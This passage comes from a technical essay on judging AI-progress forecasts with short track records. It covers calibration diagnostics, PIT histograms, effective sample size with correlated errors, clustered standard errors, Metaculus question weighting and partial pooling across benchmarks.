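Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibrating lowers the score, 0.168 − 0.133 = 0.035. Discrimination is the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant one, 0.250 − 0.133 = 0.117. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty term of 0.250, or 0.035 − 0.117 + 0.250 = 0.168.

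Splitting a Brier score into miscalibration and discrimination can explain why it is disappointing. In the Niamey data, a leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. Dimitriadis and colleagues put its miscalibration at 0.066 and its discrimination at 0.044. The model could tell wetter days from drier ones, but its probabilities were wrong. For example, rain fell on only 12.5% of the days when it forecast a chance of rain between about 17% and 38%.

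However, the recalibrated probabilities are scored on the same outcomes used to produce them. This makes them look better than they would on new data, so the miscalibration term is biased upward too. The bias is very large in a short record. Suppose that a calibrated forecaster gives five events probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Her expected Brier score, calculated exactly from the 32 possible sets of outcomes, is 0.17, of which CORP attributes 0.119 to miscalibration. The lowest miscalibration that any set of outcomes can give is 0.07.

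The measured miscalibration therefore has to be compared with what chance would produce. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) describes a test that repeatedly simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities and checks how often the simulated miscalibration exceeds the observed value. With the five forecasts above, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level if miscalibration is at least 0.21, which happens to a calibrated forecaster 4% of the time. If all five events were really coin flips, making the forecaster's distinctions between them worthless, the test would reject her forecasts 37.5% of the time.

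Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CORP's bands on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of several settings, with calibrated forecasts that took 10, 20, 50 or an unlimited number of different values. Across the sample sizes they tried, coverage of the 90% bands was generally accurate or slightly too high, especially in large samples. CORP's estimates of the true frequencies also had a smaller average squared error than those from fixed or equally filled bins at every sample size. But even bands that reflect the noise accurately can be too wide to reveal a serious error in the forecasts.

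In large-sample theory, halving the error in a reliability diagram takes four times as many outcomes if the forecaster uses a fixed set of probabilities, and eight times as many if her probabilities can take any value. Rounding forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points therefore makes them easier to check, though it discards some of what the forecaster knows.

### Checking intervals and full distributions

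When the forecast is a full distribution for a benchmark score, the usual diagnostic starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. If the forecast spreads its probability evenly from 20% to 60% and the best model scores 50%, the PIT value is 0.75. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many of them should be flat.

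The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. If the distributions are too narrow, too many results fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias. For example, if a forecaster underestimates AI progress, results will fall near the top of her distributions, so the histogram will rise to the right.

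These examples assume normal distributions and a histogram with five bars of equal width. A forecaster whose 90% intervals have 70% coverage would, in the long run, have about 30% of her PIT values in each outer bar and 13% or 14% in each of the others. If her spread were right but her central estimate were half a standard deviation too low, the bars would hold 9%, 14%, 18%, 23% and 37% of the values, from left to right.

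With few outcomes, these shapes often appear by chance. Five independent PIT values from a calibrated forecaster have only a 4% chance of producing a flat histogram, with one value in each bar. The table gives the chance that a calibrated forecaster produces patterns about as strong as those in the two examples.

| Outcomes | U shape: at least 60% of PIT values in the two outer bars | Slope: at least 70% of PIT values on one side of 0.5 |
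|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 20 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The chance of seeing some suspicious shape is higher still, because readers also notice humps and single tall bars.

A PIT histogram depends on the choice of bins, as an ordinary reliability diagram does. Gneiting and Resin therefore recommend the PIT reliability diagram, which plots, for each value u from 0 to 1, the share of PIT values at or below u. A calibrated forecaster's curve again stays close to the diagonal. Distributions that are too narrow produce an inverse S, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Estimates that are too low produce a curve below the diagonal throughout.

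To produce the consistency band, the analyst draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each outcome, plots their curve, and repeats. At the midpoint of the diagram, where the share should be 50%, the 90% band runs from 20% to 80% with five outcomes, from 30% to 70% with 20, and from 42% to 58% with 100.

A test of the whole curve is often weaker than a test aimed at one kind of error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Gneiting and Resin suggest for PIT values, uses the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal. At the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 0.56 with five outcomes, 0.29 with 20 and 0.13 with 100. For the forecaster with 70% coverage, the largest gap in the long run is only 0.11. Even with 100 outcomes, the test detects this error only if chance makes the observed gap larger, whereas counting misses would almost certainly reveal it.

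Gneiting and Resin apply these tools to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts, using 59 outcomes over almost 15 years. For forecasts one quarter ahead, part of the PIT curve fell outside its 90% band, though other diagrams showed only minor deviations. Forecasts four or more quarters ahead were much worse and scored below a constant forecast.

If a forecaster publishes only 90% intervals, there is much less to plot, because each outcome can only be below, inside or above its interval. If the forecasts are calibrated and the intervals leave equal probability on both sides, the expected shares are 5%, 90% and 5%. In the running example, ten of the 100 outcomes fell outside their intervals. If the misses were independent and the forecasts unbiased, there would be a 2% chance that at least nine of the ten were on the same side, and an 11% chance that at least eight were. The direction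 of the misses can therefore show a strong bias that isn't visible in the total, but it shows very little when there are only two or three misses.

A PIT histogram can be flat even when the forecasts are miscalibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, makes this point about rank histograms, which are closely related. It can happen when errors in different groups of forecasts cancel out. Checking the groups separately could expose these errors, but Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, notes that splitting the data makes each test less powerful.

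### What 5, 20 and 100 outcomes can reveal

The next table compares the diagnostics, assuming independent outcomes. Its three detection rates apply to different errors and significance levels, so they are best compared across each row. The U-shape test counts PIT values in the two outer bars.

| Diagnostic | 5 outcomes | 20 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram: chance that events forecast at 70% fall outside the 90% consistency band if the true frequency is 50% | 19% | 59% | 99% |
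| ECE: average for a calibrated forecaster using 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| PIT histogram: chance that a 5% test for a U shape detects 90% intervals with 70% coverage | 8% | 40% | 99% |
| Count of misses: chance that a 5% test detects the same intervals | 16% | 76% | Over 99.9% |

With only five outcomes, a reliability diagram can reveal only extreme miscalibration. If five events are each forecast at 70%, the point falls outside its band only if one or none of them happens. The ECE is nearly meaningless with so few outcomes, and listing the five PIT values is better than plotting them in a histogram. CORP still gives a reproducible diagram, but its miscalibration term is mostly noise.

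Twenty outcomes can reveal a large error if they all test the same forecast probability or the same kind of interval. A diagram that divides them evenly among five probabilities has only four outcomes at each point. If events forecast at 70% have a true frequency of 50%, the chance of detecting the error is 59% with twenty outcomes but 6% with four. With so few outcomes, counting misses or comparing the average forecast with the overall frequency is more informative than examining the shape of the curve.

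With 100 outcomes, a U shape or slope as strong as those in the examples is very unlikely to be chance, and the diagrams become useful for identifying the kind of error a forecaster makes. Smaller errors can still go undetected. Suppose events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time. If all 100 forecasts are at 70%, the point falls outside its band only 62% of the time. If the 100 forecasts are divided equally among five probabilities, the point at 70% falls outside its band only 25% of the time.

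## How much evidence is left when outcomes are correlated?

A track record provides less evidence when the forecast errors are correlated, but correlation between the raw scores does no harm by itself. Suppose three benchmarks start the year at 20%, 30% and 40%, and the best score on each rises by 30 points, so the scores move together perfectly. If the forecaster expected 48%, 63% and 69%, her errors are +2, −3 and +1 points, which have nothing obvious in common. If she had instead expected gains of 10 points, she would have been 20 points too low on all three, and we would learn little from the second and third misses after seeing the first.

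In the model from the first section, each error is the sum of a shared mistake a about the year's progress, a task-specific mistake b and the luck of the run e. The within-round correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from a. If the standard deviation is 6 points for a and 9 points for b + e, ρ is 36 / (36 + 81), or about 0.31. *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis* defines this quantity under its usual name, the intra-class correlation.

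### The effective sample size and its ceiling

Suppose a round has n outcomes, every error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(average) = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore n divided by this factor:

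effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of tasks in a round (n) grows, the effective number of independent outcomes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes, and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.3, one round is never worth more than about 3.3 independent outcomes, even with a million tasks.

Medical statisticians use the same factor, which they call the design effect, for trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, it applies to yes-or-no outcomes as well as measurements, so we can use it for hits and misses. Small correlations matter when groups are large. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a correlation of 0.05 in groups of 20 nearly doubles the required sample.

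We can apply the formula to the running example by counting a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, and defining the error as the difference from the stated 90%. If the correlation ρ between these errors is 0.3, each round of 25 tasks gives as much information as 25 / 8.2, or 3.05, independent outcomes, so the four rounds are equivalent to about 12. The standard error of coverage is then 0.3 / √12.2, or about 0.086, instead of the 0.03 it would be if the outcomes were independent.

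| ρ | Effective sample size, 4 rounds of 25 tasks | Standard error of coverage | 4 rounds of 50 tasks | 5 rounds of 25 tasks | Ceiling for 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.030 | 200 | 125 | None |
| 0.05 | 45.5 | 0.044 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.055 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 12.2 | 0.086 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.118 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.150 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

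At ρ = 0.3, doubling the tasks in every round adds 100 outcomes but raises the effective sample size only from 12.2 to 12.7. Adding a fifth round instead adds just 25 outcomes but raises it to 15.2. Adding tasks is more worthwhile when the correlation is very low. At ρ = 0.05, doubling them helps slightly more than a fifth round would.

The 90 hits in 100 correlated outcomes are roughly comparable to 11 hits in 12 independent ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for coverage is 61.5% to 99.8% with 11 hits in 12, compared with 82.4% to 95.1% with 90 hits in 100 independent outcomes. The likelihood ratio in favour of 90% coverage over 70% falls from more than 100,000:1 to roughly 5:1.

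### What a correlation of 0.3 looks like

Suppose that in nine years out of ten, progress is roughly as expected and 95.5% of the forecaster's intervals contain the result. In the tenth, a new training method raises scores everywhere and only 40.5% of the intervals do. Nobody can tell in January which kind of year is coming. Her overall coverage is 0.9 × 95.5% + 0.1 × 40.5% = 90%, so she is calibrated, and the correlation between hits in the same round is 0.30.

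However, her four-year record will probably not show 90% coverage. There is a 66% chance that no year is exceptional, in which case her coverage will be close to 95.5% and she will look slightly underconfident. There is a 29% chance of exactly one exceptional year, which lowers her expected coverage to about 82%. A binomial test on 100 outcomes that rejects at 16 or more misses would wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster 4% of the time if outcomes were independent, but it would reject her about 29% of the time.

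The value of ρ depends on what we are averaging. A moderate shared error can push every result in the same direction without pushing many outside their intervals, so hits are less correlated than the errors in percentage points. If errors are normally distributed and the intervals are calibrated, a correlation of 0.3 between hits requires a correlation of about 0.68 between errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between hits is only about 0.06, and the running example's 100 intervals are worth about 42 independent ones. PIT values from the same forecasts would have a correlation of 0.29, so their average, which can reveal bias, would be only as informative as the average of about 13 independent values. A short record can therefore contain much more evidence about whether the intervals are too narrow than about whether the forecaster is too pessimistic about progress.

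The ceiling also gives a quick check on whether a planned record can ever be long enough. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, considered a trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power would take 385 women per arm if outcomes were independent. If they are correlated, the number of teams per arm must exceed 385 times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.005 this product is 1.9, and 22 women per team are enough. At 0.07 it is 27, so 20 teams would be too few however many women each team included.

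Detecting 70% coverage with 80% power took at least 25 independent outcomes. At ρ = 0.3, a forecaster therefore needs more than 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 rounds, so at least eight. With eight rounds she would need 35 tasks in each, and with nine she would need 12. These figures are approximate because they treat correlated outcomes as a smaller number of independent ones, but four rounds are clearly too few.

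### Why another year differs from another task

We have assumed that errors in different rounds are uncorrelated. This is true for an ideal forecaster, whose probabilities are right given everything she knows. Let e₁ be her error in the first year and e₂ her error in the second. She knows e₁ when she makes the second forecast, so she adjusts for whatever it revealed. The expected value of e₂ is then zero, whatever e₁ was. The expected value of e₁ × e₂ is therefore also zero, and the errors are uncorrelated.

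The argument fails for two tasks in the same round because she learns both errors in December, too late to use one to correct the other. A surprise in June can affect all 25 tasks, even if her forecasts were all reasonable given what she knew in January.

The statistician Philip Dawid used this ordering as the basis for his prequential approach, named from "predictive" and "sequential" (Dawid, 1984, *Present Position and Potential Developments*). In his slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the forecaster repeatedly states a forecast, observes the outcome, and uses it to make the next forecast. An assessor judges the whole sequence at the end. An earlier paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, contrasts a weather forecaster who works this way each day with one who issues a whole year's daily forecasts on 31 December and then retires. An annual round of AI forecasts is much closer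 to the second case.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed when a forecaster with consistent beliefs should expect to be calibrated. She should always expect it if she learns each outcome before stating the next probability. Without that feedback, and for events she considers exchangeable (reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability), she should expect it only if she also considers them independent. For example, the forecaster facing two kinds of year gives every interval a 90% chance of containing the outcome, but she also knows in January that this year's coverage will probably be near 95% or near 40% rather than 90%.

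Feedback makes it possible to test forecasts over time without assuming that the events are independent. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, describe a test by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid for yes-or-no events. In its simplest form, with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the statistic is

Z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If the forecasts are valid, Z approaches a standard normal distribution as the sequence grows. The formula has no covariance terms because the errors are uncorrelated. An analyst can also weight each error, as long as she chooses the weight using only information available before the outcome. For example, she could check only the years that followed a major model release. But for 25 events resolved together, the denominator would need the covariances within the round, which can't be computed from the forecaster's 25 separate probabilities.

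Real forecasters may not learn this efficiently. If a forecaster keeps underestimating progress, her errors will have the same sign year after year. A calibration test is still valid in this case, because such errors are a reason to reject her forecasts. But her rounds are not independent, so a standard error that assumes they are is unreliable, and the 12 effective outcomes in the running example are an overestimate.

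### Checking dependence with full distributions

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, derived a stronger result for full distributions. If each forecast covers only the next period and is correct given all earlier outcomes, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. They therefore recommended checking uniformity with a histogram and independence with a plot of correlations between successive values. They also plotted the correlations for squares and higher powers, which can reveal missed changes in volatility. In simulated data resembling financial returns, one set of forecasts had an almost perfect histogram but failed the independence check.

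The test on real data used 4,298 days of returns on the S&P 500 share index. With four annual rounds, the usual 95% band for the correlation between successive values is ±1.96 / √4, or ±0.98. The standard formula can't give a correlation that large for any four numbers, so any set of forecasts would pass the check.

Diebold and colleagues also describe how to handle outcomes that resolve together. The forecaster states a distribution for the first task, then one for the second given the result of the first, and so on. If this joint forecast is correct, the PIT values are independent even though the outcomes are correlated.

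For example, suppose she expects 40% on each of two tasks, with standard deviations of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7 between her errors. The results are 55% and 54%. Judged separately, they have PIT values of 0.93 and 0.92 and look like two large surprises. But given a result of 55% on the first task, her forecast for the second has a mean of 50.5% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the second PIT value is only 0.69. These values depend on the order of the tasks, and 25 tasks have 25! possible orders.

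This makes full use of a round's results, but only if the forecaster states how she expects them to be correlated. After the first few tasks, her conditional forecasts already account for most of the surprise shared across that year's tasks, so the remaining results mainly test her views about individual tasks.

### When forecast periods overlap

Suppose that each January a forecaster predicts scores two years ahead. Her January 2023 forecast resolves in December 2024, and her January 2024 forecast resolves in December 2025. Both outcomes depend on what happened during 2024, and she made the second forecast before learning the result of the first, so the argument that her errors are uncorrelated no longer applies.

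If each year brings an independent surprise of the same typical size, the errors of successive two-year forecasts made annually have a correlation of 0.5, because the forecasts share one of their two years. Four such forecasts provide as much evidence as 16/7, or about 2.3, independent ones, before accounting for correlation between tasks. For three-year forecasts made annually, the correlation is 2/3 between neighbours and 1/3 between forecasts made two years apart.

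Forecasting more often at the same horizon doesn't help either. A forecaster who makes one-year forecasts every quarter can have 13 of them resolve in four years, but the average error of those 13 is only as informative as that of 3.6 independent forecasts. Four annual forecasts would be as informative as 4 independent ones. The quarterly record is slightly less informative because surprises at the beginning and end of the four years affect fewer of its forecasts.

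For forecasts made h periods ahead, Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the record into h series whose forecasts don't overlap. The analyst tests each series at 1/h of the intended significance level and rejects the forecasts if any series fails. They acknowledge that this is inefficient but expect little loss of power with the huge datasets available in finance. Four two-year forecasts would give only two series of two. If each forecast is a 90% interval for one task, a series fails at the 2.5% level only if both its intervals miss. If the intervals actually contained the outcome only 70% of the time, the test would reject the forecasts at most 18% of the time.

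Revisions can recover some of the lost information. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI will pass some threshold by the end of 2027, then raises it to 45% and later 60%. The two revisions reflect news from separate periods, even though all three probabilities concern one outcome. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) points out that successive revisions should be uncorrelated if the forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster who repeatedly revises in the same direction may be reacting too slowly.

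Testing this takes care because revisions vary in size. In the paper's example, ordinary regressions wrongly indicated that past revisions predicted later ones. The paper instead follows Dawid's approach, predicting each revision with a model fitted only to earlier data. AI forecasts are harder still to test because one model release can cause revisions to forecasts on dozens of questions in the same week, so revisions are correlated across tasks, as outcomes are.

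### Clustered standard errors and block bootstraps

The formula for the effective sample size requires a value for ρ, which we can't get from a single round. Dawid's slides include an example with many normally distributed, equally correlated observations. If we apply it to errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and ρ = 0.3, then as we add tasks, the observed spread within the round settles at 8.4 points, and the standard deviation of the average levels off at 5.5 points instead of falling to zero. The standard estimate of ρ is zero, because the shared error looks like part of the mean. Someone who has seen 24 results could still predict the 25th quite well, but that success wouldn't help them estimate how large next year's shared error will be.

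Clustered standard errors avoid estimating ρ by comparing whole rounds. If there are R rounds of equal size, cᵣ is the coverage in round r and c̄ is the average, then

standard error = √(Σ(cᵣ − c̄)² / (R(R − 1)))

Any correlation within rounds makes the round averages vary more, so the formula already accounts for it. With four rounds, though, the result depends heavily on how the misses happen to be spread across them.

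| Hits in each of four rounds of 25 | Overall coverage | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 22, 22 | 90% | 0.012 |
| 24, 24, 23, 19 | 90% | 0.048 |
| 25, 25, 25, 15 | 90% | 0.100 |

The standard error in the first row is below the 0.03 that fully independent outcomes would give. This could mean the correlation is low, but four similar years can also easily occur by chance. In the example with two kinds of year, two-thirds of records contain no exceptional year. The clustered standard error for those records is typically around 0.02, while the true standard error is 0.086.

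This happens because the variation among R rounds has only R − 1 degrees of freedom. If round averages are normally distributed, a nominal 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the true value 81% of the time with three rounds, 86% with four and 88% with five. Student's t-distribution corrects this by replacing 1.96 with 4.30, 3.18 and 2.78 respectively. For the middle row of the table, the corrected interval runs from 75% to beyond 100%. The correction still relies on normality, which is a poor assumption when most years are ordinary and a few are very bad.

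A bootstrap instead draws many new samples from the record, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Drawing individual outcomes would break up the correlation, so a block bootstrap draws whole groups of neighbouring outcomes. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, used a block bootstrap for Australian thunderstorm forecasts. A storm covers many neighbouring grid cells and bad weather can last for days, so their blocks spanned both spatial dimensions and time. They set the block length in each dimension to the square root of that dimension's length, which is nine or ten days for a 90-day summer.

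With four annual rounds, a block bootstrap would use two-year blocks and draw only two of them for each new sample. Even if each round is its own block, drawing four rounds with replacement gives only 35 different combinations, compared with 10 for three rounds and 126 for five. More importantly, the bootstrap can only reuse years already in the record, so if none of them was exceptional, no new sample will contain an exceptional year. With R rounds, the bootstrap also understates the variance of the average by a factor of (R − 1)/R, which makes it a quarter too small when there are four rounds.

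Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* shows how misleading this can be, using questions instead of rounds as the unit. One bot had answered questions with a total weight of five. A bootstrap gave a 95% interval of −4 to 10 for its average lead over the professional forecasters, while a t-test gave −115 to 130. Metaculus concluded that bootstrapping is unreliable with fewer than ten scores and chose the t-test as its standard method. A record of AI forecasts that gains one round a year would take a decade to reach that threshold.

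### Weighting related questions

When there are too few outcomes to estimate a correlation, an organiser can assume one. Metaculus did this for its 2024 tournament by giving related questions less weight. Its example is a set of questions about which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the 15 questions would count as one. Since the outcomes partly depend on local conditions, the questions should count as somewhere between one and 15.

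For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5, and six get a total of 2.4. Sixty-four questions about which team will win a basketball championship get a total of about 6. Unrelated questions keep a weight of 1. The t-test also uses the sum of the weights in place of the number of questions, which increases the standard error and reduces the degrees of freedom.

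The weighting changed the bot leaderboard a lot. Metaculus's mf-bot-1, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 13th to 6th. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast more than 100 questions. These changes show how much the ranking depended on treating related questions as separate evidence, though they don't prove that the weighted ranking is more accurate.

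The weights behave differently from the effective sample size as a group grows.

| Questions in the group | Total weight under the Metaculus formula | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

For groups smaller than six, the formula gives less total weight than a correlation of 0.3 would justify. The two agree almost exactly at six, and the formula gives more weight for larger groups. Each doubling of a large group adds about one to its total weight, without limit, whereas the effective sample size for a fixed correlation ρ can't exceed 1/ρ. The formula therefore implies a correlation that falls as the group grows, from 0.5 with three questions to 0.19 with 25 and 0.10 with 1,000. There is no reason for adding benchmarks to a round to make the existing ones less correlated.

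This hardly matters for the tournament, where the largest group had six questions. But if we treated each round of the running example as a group of 25, the formula would give 18 outcomes instead of 12, and the forecaster could keep raising that number by adding tasks. A fixed ρ is safer for large rounds, even though someone has to choose its value.

Metaculus has another rule for repeated questions. The first instance gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, partly because forecasters can copy their earlier predictions. A question asked four years in a row would count as about 2.1 questions. That seems too harsh for new forecasts over non-overlapping years, each made after the forecaster has seen the previous result, though it may suit someone who repeats the same mistake every year.

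Metaculus acknowledges that its weights are partly subjective and don't capture the full covariance between questions. Separate groups get no discount for resolving in the same quarter, so a surprise that affects several groups still counts more than once. That may be a small problem for a tournament that mixes elections, epidemics and prices. But a single new model can change the best score on AI benchmarks in many different subjects, even though those benchmarks could look like separate groups.

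## Can many tasks or benchmarks stand in for many rounds?

Many tasks can only partly stand in for many rounds. In the model from the first section, extra tasks help us estimate the usual size of the task-specific mistake (b), but we need extra rounds to estimate the usual size of the shared mistake about the year's progress (a).

### What extra tasks can measure

Suppose the shared error a follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and varies independently from round to round. With many tasks, a round's average error is almost exactly a, because the task-specific errors cancel out. An analyst can then estimate the standard deviation of a from the average errors of R rounds. If the estimate is s, the 95% confidence interval runs from

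s × √(R / χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s × √(R / χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with R degrees of freedom. For four rounds these are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. An analyst who estimates the typical shared error at 6 points can't rule out 4 points or 17.

The analyst estimates the task-specific error from the spread of errors around each round's average. Each round of 25 tasks provides 24 degrees of freedom, so four rounds provide 96. The table gives both confidence intervals as multiples of the estimate.

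| Record | Shared standard deviation | Task-specific standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 25 tasks | 0.45 to 32 | 0.78 to 1.39 |
| 4 rounds of 25 tasks | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 4 rounds of 100 tasks | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.93 to 1.07 |
| 10 rounds of 25 tasks | 0.70 to 1.8 | 0.92 to 1.10 |

With 25 tasks a year, an analyst would need 96 years of data to estimate the shared standard deviation as precisely as four years of data allow for the task-specific one. Even this assumes that the forecaster has no general bias. If the analyst also has to estimate that bias, which is the average of *a*, the interval for the shared standard deviation after four rounds widens to between 0.57 and 3.7 times the estimate.

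### The case for pooling

Pooling means judging the forecasts for different tasks together as one sample, and for some purposes one round is enough. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals extend 10 points to each side of her central estimates, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. Her 25 errors that year turn out to have a standard deviation of 9 points around their own average. If her intervals were right and her errors independent, the chance of a spread that large would be less than one in a thousand. Correlation wouldn't explain the spread, because equally correlated errors would lie closer together than independent ones. Even if the errors had no shared component, intervals this narrow would contain only about 73% of results.

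This test can show that her intervals are too narrow, but not that they are wide enough. If the 25 errors lie close together, her intervals may still be too narrow, because a shared error moves all the results without spreading them out.

Pooling can also reveal a bias that affects many tasks. Barnston (2010) evaluated near-global seasonal forecasts that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society had issued since 1997, and found that they gave too little probability to above-normal temperatures. A likely reason was that the forecasting system didn't include changing greenhouse gas concentrations. Chance could easily produce a few warm seasons at one location, but it is much less likely to produce the same error in many places over many years.

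AI forecasters could have a similar bias towards underestimating progress, but one round can't distinguish a lasting bias from a single surprising year. If each round's average error is equally likely to be positive or negative, four rounds have a one in eight chance of all erring in the same direction. A test that uses only the direction of the errors needs six rounds to bring this chance below 5%, however many tasks each round contains.

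The best argument for pooling is that it needn't treat all tasks as identical. Partial pooling makes a separate estimate for each task, then moves it towards the average of all tasks. Suppose a forecaster has covered four tasks for four years. Her average errors (result minus forecast) are +12 points for coding, +6 for mathematics, +4 for science and −2 for translation, so the overall average is +5. We want to know how much of the difference in error between tasks will last.

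1. The four averages have a variance of 33.3.
2. Suppose task-specific luck has a standard deviation of 8 points in a single year. Averaged over four years, it has a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16.
3. Lasting differences between tasks therefore have an estimated variance of 33.3 − 16 = 17.3.
4. Each task keeps 17.3 / 33.3, or 52%, of its distance from the overall average.

| Task | Its own average error | Partially pooled estimate of its bias |
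|---|---|---|
| Coding | +12 | +8.6 |
| Mathematics | +6 | +5.5 |
| Science | +4 | +4.5 |
| Translation | −2 | +1.4 |

If we judged translation by its own record, we would conclude that the forecaster is slightly too optimistic about it. Partial pooling instead gives an estimate that she is slightly too pessimistic about translation, as she is about the other tasks, and that chance lowered the translation results. The figure of 17.3 is very rough because it comes from only four tasks, and adding tasks would improve it.

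Partial pooling also gives a starting estimate of the bias for a new benchmark, here +5 points, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for lasting differences between tasks. This is useful because benchmarks often saturate before they have much of a record. But it requires treating the new benchmark as exchangeable with the old ones, which may be unreasonable if the old ones are exams and the new one consists of unsolved research problems.

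The yearly shared errors affect all four task averages equally, so they cancel out when we compare tasks, but they don't cancel out of the overall average. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 6 points a year, its average over four years has a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the overall +5 is 4.2 points with four tasks, and would still be 3.0 with 400. The forecaster could therefore learn a lot about on which tasks she is more pessimistic than usual, without establishing that she is too pessimistic in general.

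Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used the same idea to make forecasts rather than check them. They had at most 30 learning curves per dataset, each showing how a language model's performance changed with more training or more data. Their method assumes that the curves vary around a shared average and that related curves deviate from it in similar ways. It predicted curves for model sizes it had no data on better than the competing methods they tried. This is good evidence that partial pooling works when data are scarce. But the experiments tested predictions across related models and languages, not across years of AI progress, so they don't show how well the method would handle a surprise that shifts every curve.

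### How pooled results can mislead

Pooled coverage can match the stated level even when coverage in each domain does not. Suppose a forecaster publishes 100 intervals at 90%, half of them about coding and half about science. All 50 coding results fall inside their intervals, but only 40 of the 50 science results do, so her pooled coverage is exactly 90%. Her coding intervals are probably wider than they need to be, and anyone who relies on her science intervals will see results fall outside them twice as often as she said.

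Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem in this record. If the intervals were independent and equally likely to miss, all ten misses would fall in science only about 0.06% of the time. A shorter record is much less helpful. With 20 intervals and two misses, both would fall in science by chance 24% of the time. The analyst also has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because any record with ten misses in 100 contains a set of 50 intervals with no misses.

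A surprise that affects every task is harder to deal with because forecasters can't detect it in advance, however they group past results. Suppose a forecaster estimates from her four-year record that the shared error has a standard deviation of 6 points and the task-specific error has one of 9 points. The combined standard deviation is 10.8 points, so she sets her next 90% intervals at ±17.8 points. If a new training method then raises every score by 40 points more than she expected, about 99% of her intervals will miss. If a forecaster had 90 hits in 100 and then missed all 25 tasks the following year, her coverage would fall to 72%.

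How much this matters depends on what the forecast is about. The 95% confidence interval for the shared standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 17 points, and we can calculate the true coverage of her intervals at each end.

| Forecast for next year | 90% interval based on her estimates | Coverage if the shared standard deviation is 3.6 points | Coverage if it is 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one task | ±17.8 points | 93% | 64% |
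| Average score on 25 tasks | ±10.3 points | 99% | 45% |

Averaging over 25 tasks removes most of the task-specific error but leaves the error the tasks share, which she knows much less about. A record with many tasks and few rounds is therefore more useful for judging forecasts of individual benchmarks than for judging claims about AI progress in general. People who use AI forecasts to make policy are often more interested in the general claims.

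### How closely benchmark scores move together

Researchers usually measure how benchmark scores vary together by comparing many models on the same benchmarks. One method finds the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that psychologists developed a related method, factor analysis, to separate what test results have in common from what is specific to each test.

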